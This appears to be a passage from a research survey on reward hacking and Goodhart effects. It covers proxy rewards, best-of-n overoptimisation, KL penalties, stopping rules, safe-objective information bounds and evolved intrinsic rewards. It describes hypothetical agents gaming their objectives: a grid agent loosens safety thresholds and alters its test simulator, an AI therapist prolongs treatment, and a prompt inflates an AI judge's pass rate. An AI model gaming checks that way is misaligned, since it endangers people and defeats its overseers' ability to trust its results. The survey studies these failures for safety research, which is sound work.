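All five proxies correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on each without restraint led to reward hacking. This is good evidence that the definition fits recognised cases of reward hacking. It does not show that correlated proxies usually fail, because the researchers chose tasks where they expected failure. In earlier experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues, deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. For the language model, the "true" reward was only a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough training could exploit it too.

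The failures all happen because training takes the agent into situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Human drivers, for example, hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the base policy provides almost no evidence about whether average speed tracks the real goal when someone does. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore argue for keeping the trained policy close to the base policy, while *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of sufficiently correlated proxies.

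### Rewarding a step towards the goal

A proxy can fail even if it includes everything the designer wants and gives the goal by far the largest reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with an agent that moves between three states: waiting, preparation and the goal. From waiting, the agent can try to reach preparation, but each attempt is unlikely to succeed. From preparation, it can stay or go on to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to waiting. Waiting is worth 0, preparation −1 because it is unpleasant or costly, and the goal is worth a large amount.

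Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1 per cent chance of success. A full round then takes 102 steps on average, with 100 spent waiting, one preparing and one at the goal. The true reward for the round is 99, or about 0.97 a step. Now suppose the designer gives the preparation state a reward of 5 to encourage progress.

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
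|---|---|---|
| Keep going to the goal | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in preparation | 5 | −1 |

The agent gets the most reward by preparing forever, which is the worst thing it can do. Visiting the goal gives a reward of 100 but commits the agent to another long wait, while preparing gives 5 at every step. Even a reward of 1 for preparing is enough to keep it preparing forever.

The example also shows that a high correlation between the flawed reward and the true one can mislead. Under a sensible base policy that keeps going to the goal, the correlation is 0.998, because the agent spends so little time preparing that the error in that state barely affects the figure. Training on the flawed reward then makes the error matter at every step.

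Marklund and colleagues worry most about reward models, which can acquire this flaw without anybody adding a bonus. People comparing two clips tend to prefer the one that seems to be leading somewhere good. The standard method assumes that they judge only what happens within the clip, so it can credit a promising state with reward that belongs to what comes later. In the example, the preparation state is almost as promising as the goal, because the goal is the next step. The researchers prove that if people compare single steps and take future prospects fully into account, the learned reward reflects only those prospects. Longer clips should produce a mixture of prospects and true reward, and in the example a mixture with just over 2 per cent prospects would be enough to trap the agent.

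Their theorem says that any given degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the worst policy if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again. But slight confusion is not dangerous in every environment, and with the numbers above, a reward of 0.9 for preparing would do no harm. An environment is sensitive to slight confusion when the agent can reach the most rewarding states only rarely and can remain in some promising but unrewarding state indefinitely.

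Some real tasks have both. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which a learned reward gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward.

They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then build up to longer periods. A reward model trained on therapists' judgements might reward each short success. Because a cured patient no longer needs the therapist and brings no further reward, the system could collect more reward by repeating the first exercise forever.

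The potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell would not create this trap, because an agent gains nothing from them by staying in a promising state. A designer who writes a bonus by hand can give it that form. This is harder with a reward model, because nobody knows how much of each prediction is reward and how much is anticipation.

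## Does stronger optimisation make a flawed objective more dangerous?

The theorem that maximising a proxy drives omitted features to their minimum describes the result of a completed search. In practice, designers decide how hard to search, and an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows why that decision matters. In the example, a language model gives one of three answers to a prompt.

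| Answer | How often the model gives it | Real quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is 60 per cent real quality and 40 per cent a spurious feature that the third answer has a lot of. It looks like a good proxy because its correlation with quality over the model's ordinary answers is 0.88. Strong enough training on it lowers average quality from 0.743 to 0.4. A simpler method, best-of-*n* sampling, shows the steps in between. The developer draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The third answer wins whenever it is drawn, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

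| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping the third answer | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With a few draws, selection mostly replaces the second answer with the first, but with many draws, the rare third answer nearly always appears. With 19 or more draws, the result is worse on average than a single random answer. The proxy score never falls, so it doesn't show this decline, and a developer who compared one draw with five would conclude that more selection is better.

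More pressure does no harm if the proxy's top choice is good. If the third answer scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, average quality would keep climbing towards 0.9 as the developer drew more answers. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simpler case, in which a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly. When the top choice is bad, making it rarer only delays the damage. If the model gave the third answer once in 5,000 times, it would take about 1,800 draws to bring average quality below its starting level.

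### Measuring the curve

Real answers have no known quality score, so tracing how quality changes as optimisation gets stronger would take many human ratings, which would be very expensive to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a second reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

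They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, and π(*y*) is the new model's. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the new model often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. In the example above, always giving the first answer has a KL of 0.7, and always giving the third has a KL of 3.9. Best-of-*n* sampling has a KL of about log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is roughly 6 for 1,000 draws.

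With *d* for the square root of the KL, two formulas fitted the gold scores well, one for best-of-*n* and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, so halving β doubles both. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several on their data, which risks overfitting. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

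Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 it hardly beat guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL. This is some evidence that a more capable system need not exploit a reward model sooner. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and the researchers warn that neither language model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

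The curves are also limited because they use the gold model's score to measure quality. A fall in that score means that it has diverged from the proxy's score. An answer that both models overrate counts as an improvement, and two reward models built in similar ways probably share many mistakes. Real quality could therefore start to decline before the gold model's score does.

### How much optimisation the data can support

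The 2022 experiments did not produce a clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL, the gain in real quality is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

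where σ is the spread of quality among answers and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of *n* random draws from a bell curve beats the average by roughly σ√(2 log *n*), and choosing it costs a KL of about log *n*. This gives the limit from *K*. The limit from *M* arises because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, and a system has no basis for choosing among the rest. The sensible KL budget therefore grows with log(*pM*). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

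To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest quality each proxy reached when choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in *M*. A curve based on log *M* explained 99.0 per cent, so we cannot tell from those data which curve is right, though the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when simulated noise made a third of the labels wrong.

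Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log *M*) by only 40 per cent, which is rather discouraging in practice. The experiments still relied on a gold model instead of people, and selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new policy.

*Reward hacking* surveys by Wang and colleagues report a similar decline at high KL for methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. For best-of-*n* and some related methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which real quality has a single turning point, which can be a peak or a dip, as selection becomes stronger. A dip might occur if the proxy overrates a fairly common poor answer but gives its highest score to a rare excellent one. Quality would then fall at first and later rise, so a designer who saw only the fall would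 be wrong to assume that it would continue.

### Staying close to the starting model

The usual brake is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With it, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{proxy}] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where λ sets the price of distance. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the three-answer example, average quality is 0.82 when λ is 0.1, 0.86 when it is 0.03, 0.78 when it is 0.01 and 0.42 when it is 0.003. The penalty helps because the third answer is rare at first, which makes it expensive to give often. But the developer has to find the right λ, and the proxy score will always favour a lower one.

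Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training sooner. It did not improve quality at a given KL, though they suspected that this depended on their settings.

A deeper problem arises if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as real quality plus an error and examine how quickly large errors become rare. An error has a heavy tail if the chance of it exceeding *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. A model can raise its average score by about 1 by giving answers overrated by 10 points a tenth of the time, or answers overrated by 1,000 points a thousandth of the time. The table compares the KL divergence each option requires when the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³ (a heavy tail) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (a light one).

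| Size of error | Share of answers | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty for reaching a given average score shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger. The model can reach any average score while staying almost identical to its starting point, and its other answers need not improve. The "catastrophe" in the paper's title means only that real quality ends up no better than before. The paper also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit.

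Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. Scores for ordinary chatbot answers looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would badly overrate. If 1 per cent of answers had used the best example they found, the KL divergence would have been about 13 and the average score would have risen by less than 0.03. For these models, the KL penalty should therefore be hard to evade in this way. A reward based on sales or views might behave differently, because a few cases can be far larger than all the others. Capping the reward removes this particular danger.

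Quality can still collapse when errors are light-tailed. In the three-answer example, no error is larger than 0.24, but quality collapses because the most overrated answer is also the worst. The more optimistic theorem rules this out by assuming that error and quality are independent, and the researchers acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate this assumption.

KL divergence from the starting model is also an unreliable measure of danger. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training without a penalty for moving away from that model. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved away without immediately collapsing, but one with 2.8 billion was severely overoptimised at a similar KL. Well-tuned training with the penalty remained stable. Wahi explains that no fixed distance is safe for every system, because a large change may take a model to where the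 proxy is accurate, while a small one may favour a mistake the starting model was already close to making. In one commercial system, a revised prompt adopted the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not improve.

### Stopping before the decline

Another way to limit the damage is to stop training before quality starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to work out when to stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps less. The expected total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and training moves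 through it in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

As long as the angle between the proxy and the goal is less than 90 degrees, training improves both at first. Training then reaches a face of the shape and can only move along it. The direction that still raises the proxy may now reduce performance on the goal.

A two-dimensional example shows how stronger optimisation can start to do harm. Suppose a report can contain up to 10 useful points and up to 30 sentences of filler. Each useful point adds 1 to both the proxy score and the report's value to the reader. Each sentence of filler adds 0.5 to the proxy score but subtracts 0.2 from the value to the reader.

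| Stage | Useful points | Filler sentences | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No useful points left to add | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 9 |
| End of training | 10 | 30 | 25 | 4 |

The turn can be detected from the proxy, which rises more slowly once training hits the face. If the designer knows that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ, the rule is to stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. Here the angle is about 38 degrees, so the threshold is 62 per cent. The rate along the face is only 45 per cent, so the rule correctly stops training at 9. A designer who thought the angle was at most 20 degrees would have set the threshold at 34 per cent and continued training to the bottom row.

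The rule is cautious because it guards against every goal within the angle. If the reader had valued filler at +0.2, the goal would have kept rising from 11 to 16, and stopping would have missed that increase.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, using proxies that mixed the true reward with a second random one. True reward fell from its peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. In the rest, maximum optimisation pressure did as well as any weaker setting. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss when four cases in five needed no protection, though it may be justified where a fall would be dangerous. The rule is also hard to apply to a large system, because someone must estimate both the action frequencies and the angle. Occasional expert judgements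 of the real goal, where available, can help to estimate the angle.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* what would happen if an extremely capable agent had no such limit and its rewards depended only on outcomes. Such rewards are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but they also leave the agent free to use methods nobody has thought of.

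Catastrophe can be defined by two reference points, as in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, though the ones used here differ from that paper's. The first is the result of the best policy someone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or what people want. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of competently maximising a reward unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot with such a reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

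A hypothetical agent that maintains an electricity grid's software illustrates the danger. It is rewarded for keeping the number of power cuts low and for code that passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the number of power cuts, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be less dangerous because it would struggle to get any change to the code accepted.

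The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's wishes that a safe objective must contain. In its simplest version, every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and a share *s* of them is safe. The designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. Each outcome has a probability *p* of being attainable. For the agent's result to be safe with a probability of at least *v*, the objective must contain at least this many bits:

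$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{s} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-s}\right]$$

The term in brackets is the information needed to put a safe outcome at the top of a list often enough. The factor 1/*p* appears because the agent will take the highest-scoring outcome that turns out to be attainable, so the designer needs safe outcomes near the top for many different circumstances.

If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designer wants a 50 per cent chance of safety, the bracketed term is about 4 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective needs at least 4 million bits. A person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, about 13 times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used. Collecting that many would be expensive but conceivable. Marklund and colleagues suggest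 that a coding agent would need far more information, perhaps terabytes to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of contingencies.

They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy, optimised with some limited degree of pressure, does better than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. Similarly, in the three-answer example, five draws are better than either one or a hundred. But the theorem shows only that a good combination exists, not how to find it or how large the benefit will be.

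### How far the catastrophe result applies

The main theorem assumes that a designer who learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the value of any other. This is false for most things people care about. For example, someone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in another city is bad too.

A second version of the theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups, with the same value throughout each group. The factor 1/*p* then depends on the chance of reaching at least one outcome in the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems too pessimistic for broad groups. Many different futures count as "the grid keeps running with its safety thresholds intact", and a capable agent could almost always reach one of them. If the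 chance were 90 per cent, the factor would be 1.1 instead of a million. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether safe outcomes form a few broad groups that people can describe or many scattered ones, which the theorem does not establish. People would also have to turn the description into a reward that the agent cannot satisfy in some unintended way, which the grid's designers failed to do.

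The objective is also fixed before the agent acts. In practice, an engineer who noticed the loosened thresholds would change the reward, and the researchers agree that designers can usually correct a particular failure once they know about it. They expect that an agent that keeps learning what people want will need less information at the outset. But correction works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the agent does not prevent the change.

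According to the abstract, the results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial development of AI. This is too strong a description of whole systems. Developers train language models partly to imitate human-written text, which rewards the model's actions rather than their consequences, and they often penalise the model for moving away from that starting point.

The theorem describes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy, which no trained system does. Developers stop training after a limited time and then usually deploy the model with its parameters frozen, so it may not be maximising any objective when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. Their result doesn't identify a level of capability at which the danger begins, and the two model sizes that Gao and colleagues compared reached their peaks at almost the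 same KL. Still, agents that have looked for how an evaluation was scored are searching more widely than the models of 2022 could. The same reward that worked well for one model may therefore fail for a more capable successor, because the successor can find options that the first model never tried.

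## Why can a reward that differs from fitness serve fitness better?

A learner with little time or a poor memory can do better on a goal when its reward differs from that goal. For example, an animal's fitness depends on leaving descendants, but the animal cannot learn much from the number of grandchildren it has, because by the time that number is known, it has no chance left to act on it. Rewards such as food, warmth and play give the animal feedback every day, while it can still use it.

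### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this idea precise. They separate two things that designers usually treat as one. A fitness function scores a learner's whole lifetime from the outside, and the learner need not see the score. The reward function only guides the learning. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness. A year later Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this as

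$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, e\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here *h* is the complete record of one lifetime and *F*(*h*) is its fitness. The inner average is over the lifetimes learner *A* might have in environment *e* while learning from reward *r*. The outer average is over environments drawn from a distribution *P*. The arg max is the reward with the highest average fitness in 𝓡, the set of rewards the learner could have.

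Since 𝓡 includes a reward that simply copies fitness, the best reward by definition can't do worse than the copy. The experiments are therefore interesting mainly for how much better it does and why. The formula also defines the best reward for a particular learner *A*, so another algorithm may need a different one. This fits what Booth and colleagues found when they ranked the same rewards under different algorithms.

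### A penalty for thirst

Booth and colleagues took their Hungry Thirsty task from this work. In the task, an agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. In the original version, walls divide a 6 by 6 grid into four rooms, and food and water lie in two corners that change from one lifetime to the next. Fitness is the number of meals, and drinking does not count toward it. Singh and colleagues gave their agents lifetimes of 75,000 steps and tried 3,240 rewards, each with the learning and exploration rates that suited it best.

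| State of the agent | Best reward found |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 0.5 |

Under this reward, a hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 for each step it is thirsty. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps, so it is worth roughly 0.4, a little less than an ordinary meal. Every reward that beat the best eating-only reward penalized thirst, and performance peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. With much larger penalties, agents were seldom thirsty but did not eat often enough. The third row oddly gives a higher reward for being fed and thirsty than for being fed and not thirsty. The exact numbers there may mean little, because agents were so rarely fed that the researchers left those cases out of their analysis.

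An agent rewarded only for eating would eventually value water too, because it would learn to predict that drinking leads to meals. This would be slow, because the agents used Q-learning, which corrects the estimate for each step from the estimate for the next one, so the value of a meal spreads back to the drink one step at a time. A penalty for thirst gives the agent a reason to drink from the first drink onwards. The penalty helps in every lifetime because every agent needs water, but each agent still has to learn which corner the water is in. The researchers describe the reward as capturing what all the environments have in common, and learning as capturing what is particular to one of them.

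Even the small penalty for being hungry seems to matter. The simplest eating-only reward, which is positive for meals and 0 otherwise, did very badly. Adding a constant to a reward does not change which policy is best, so also penalizing hungry steps leaves the agent's task essentially the same. However, the penalty makes the agent explore. Its estimates start close to zero, so if each ordinary step is penalized, whatever it has tried soon looks worse than what it has not tried.

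### Practice before there is any food

In a second experiment, the same grid held two boxes in random corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opened it, the food stayed for one step and then escaped, so the agent had to eat at once. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In one, agents lived for 10,000 steps and the boxes always held food. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

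| State of the agent | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in the second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.05 |
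| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both columns, a hungry agent earns more reward by opening a box than by doing anything else. When food came late, agents with the best reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. They learned where the boxes were and how to reach them, so they ate at nearly full speed as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best eating-only reward began learning only at step 10,000 that opening boxes leads to food. Somebody who watched only the first half would have seen an agent collecting reward for something that looked useless, like the boat in the lagoon.

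Agents with the best reward also learned a better routine, running back and forth between the two boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter, so an agent eats more this way than by waiting. Agents with the eating-only reward mostly waited beside one box. With some other rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but often failed to eat the food inside.

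Singh and colleagues relate this to the question of why animals explore and play without an external reward. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work on mechanical puzzles for hours for no reward. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and children explore too soon after birth to have learned that it leads to food. If evolution selected rewards for their effect on fitness across many environments, it could well have made such behaviour rewarding in itself. On this view, play and sex differ only in how directly they lead to descendants. The experiments by Singh and colleagues show that a search can produce such rewards, but not that animals' curiosity arose this way.

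### What the reward makes up for

The most extreme result comes from a foraging task with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see a worm only when standing on it. The agent plans with a model of the world that doesn't record where it has already looked.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
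|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly for actions not tried recently, partly for eating | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded for exactly what the researchers wanted did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted worms in places where it had once found them, so it got stuck. The best reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. This term rises from 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago to 0.99 for one last taken 100 steps ago, so the agent kept searching the corridors systematically. A potential-based bonus could not have produced this search, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy according to the agent's own model was the one that got it stuck.

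Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a different reward helps because it compensates for some limit of the agent. In longer runs of the foraging task, an agent with a proper memory of where it had looked ate about 55 per cent more than the agent with the best reward, which had only partly made up for the lack of that memory. The reward also depended on a record of past actions that was missing from the agent's own description of its situation, so some of the benefit came from extra information rather than from the change of goal.

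A separate experiment tested foresight by letting the agent see the worm but limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. With zero steps of planning, the agent moved at random under any reward. It never needed to plan more than eight steps ahead, so with eight or more the eating-only reward was already optimal. Between those limits, the reward for untried actions helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. When the worm is too far away to include in a plan, the agent has no reason to prefer one move to another, and the added reward at least makes it search in an orderly way.

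So the advantage does seem to disappear for an unlimited learner. Sorg and colleagues call this a conjecture, but it is close to true by definition, because their unlimited agent follows the best possible rule for acting on everything observed so far. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, similarly concluded that a person who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by caring only about descendants. But an agent that merely has enough time to find the best policy eventually can still benefit from a reward that speeds up learning, because fitness depends on its whole lifetime, including the clumsy early part.

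A flawed reward may become more dangerous as systems become more capable. If Sorg and colleagues' pattern holds more widely, highly capable learners also have less to gain from a reward that differs from the goal. The evidence for the pattern is thin, since the test of foresight used a grid of nine squares. But in a standard task they had not designed, swinging up a two-jointed arm, they also found that a reward for height helped at all but the coarsest level of detail in the agent's estimates.

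### What the search requires

Finding these rewards took a lot of computing. Testing each of the 54,000 rewards in the boxes task for a single 20,000-step lifetime takes more than a billion steps, and the researchers averaged over many lifetimes. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, a later paper in the same line of work, notes that such exhaustive search does not scale. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents an alternative that adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime, using the agent's experience and knowledge of how the agent works.

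The search also needs a fitness function, which more computing cannot supply. In these experiments, the researchers chose to define fitness as the number of meals. A designer who cannot measure the intended goal has to use a proxy for fitness, and the search will then find whichever reward raises that proxy most. The results support using a reward that differs from the goal only when somebody can check its effect on the goal.

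### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates the evolution of rewards without a fitness score, which is closer to how animals' rewards arose than an exhaustive search is. The simulated agents roam an enclosure, gain energy by eating, and lose it by moving and by staying alive. An agent with more energy is more likely to have a child and less likely to die. The child inherits its parent's reward with random changes, but none of what the parent has learned. The reward has two weights, one for food and one for the effort of moving.

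The weights started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. After 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was positive for almost every agent in all five runs, and usually above 4. The weight on movement was slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that rewarding movement helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food, but wastes energy once they know how to forage. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the weight on movement was mostly negative in all five runs. When food was very easy to find, neither weight evolved much.

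In a version with poisonous food, agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating poison, although it reduced their energy. Their reward for ordinary food was higher, and that was apparently enough for them to survive. Selection seems to have determined the reward that mattered most, while the others drifted. An evolved reward that differs from fitness may therefore be a useful adaptation, or just an error that does too little harm for selection to remove it.

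Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach and built a reward to match fitness. While agent *i* is alive, it earns at each step

$$r^i = \sum_{j\ \text{alive}} k(g^i, g^j)$$

where *k* is the share of its genes that agent *j* also carries. The sum includes the agent itself, so one with two living siblings that each share half its genes earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. When it dies, it gets a final reward for the copies of its genes that others will carry in future, with later copies counting for less.

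In a world where agents gather food, fight and reproduce, this reward led to larger populations and longer lives than a standard evolutionary algorithm did. When the researchers put the best families from each method together, those from the evolutionary algorithm quickly died out. With a denser version of the reward, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives eat them, which passed their food on to the family.

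Abrantes and colleagues did not compare a reward that copies fitness with one that differs from it, so their result does not show that the second kind is worse. They compared their method with one that evolves policies directly, which they note was not designed for worlds with many learners. Their agents also kept what earlier generations had learned, which gave the learner far more than one lifetime of experience, and copying fitness should work best under that condition. In their harder experiment, with sexual reproduction, they too used the denser reward to speed up training. They describe their reward as always aligned with fitness but not guaranteed to be the best one, and as possible only in a simulation, where something outside the agent can count its genes.

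### When the environment changes

The formula for the best reward averages over only the environments in *P*. If the boxes became permanently empty and food appeared elsewhere, an agent with the reward for constant food would still earn 0.1 or 0.2 each time it opened a box. John and colleagues explain addiction similarly. They describe dopamine, a chemical messenger, as one of the brain's proxies for value. Bursts of dopamine accompany unexpected rewards and strengthen the neural connections behind the actions that led to them, which normally helps a person learn what is worth doing. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine signals directly, so the brain overvalues taking the drug whatever else it does to the person. With repeated use the system becomes less sensitive, so the person needs larger doses and cares less about other things. Natural selection could not have prepared the brain for every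 chemical that has this effect.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that people who take drugs are showing what they prefer, which would mean that no proxy has failed. John and colleagues reply that this rules out proxy failure by assumption. Their reply is strong if the goal is fitness or health, which can be measured independently of people's choices. It is less decisive if the goal is a person's own wellbeing, which calls for other evidence, such as repeated attempts to stop. Their account also reinterprets known findings without offering a new test. As they acknowledge, most people keep such impulses in check, and childhood experience, laws and social pressure all affect who becomes addicted. A reward signal that drugs can exploit is probably only part of the explanation of addiction.

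With peacocks, the change in the environment comes from other animals. If only healthy males can grow large tails, a peahen that prefers large tails will tend to choose a good father. But her preference also favours any male that grows a large tail, healthy or not. A news page from the University of Bonn (2023) describes the resulting arms race, in which tails grew until the harm to fitness outweighed the advantage in mating. John and colleagues give a more direct example of males strengthening a signal without improving the quality it indicates. Many female birds and fish prefer males with red, orange or yellow colouring from pigments called carotenoids, and biologists often regard this colouring as a sign of health. Some male fish make a different pigment that may take fewer resources to make, and some male birds have feather structures that look more colourful without extra pigment.

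Many biologists doubt that such deception can last. Females that fell for it would have weaker offspring, so selection should favour females that rely on signals that are hard to fake. One influential theory is that an extravagant tail is a reliable signal because it is so wasteful that only a strong male can grow and carry one. Other biologists reject that theory, and Darwin thought that animals could come to prefer ornaments that reveal nothing about fitness. John and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute, but they note that the conclusion often depends on which parts of the system the modeller assumes have stopped changing. The pigment example shows that males can inflate the signal, but showing that the preference harms females would require evidence that they do worse with it than by choosing at random.

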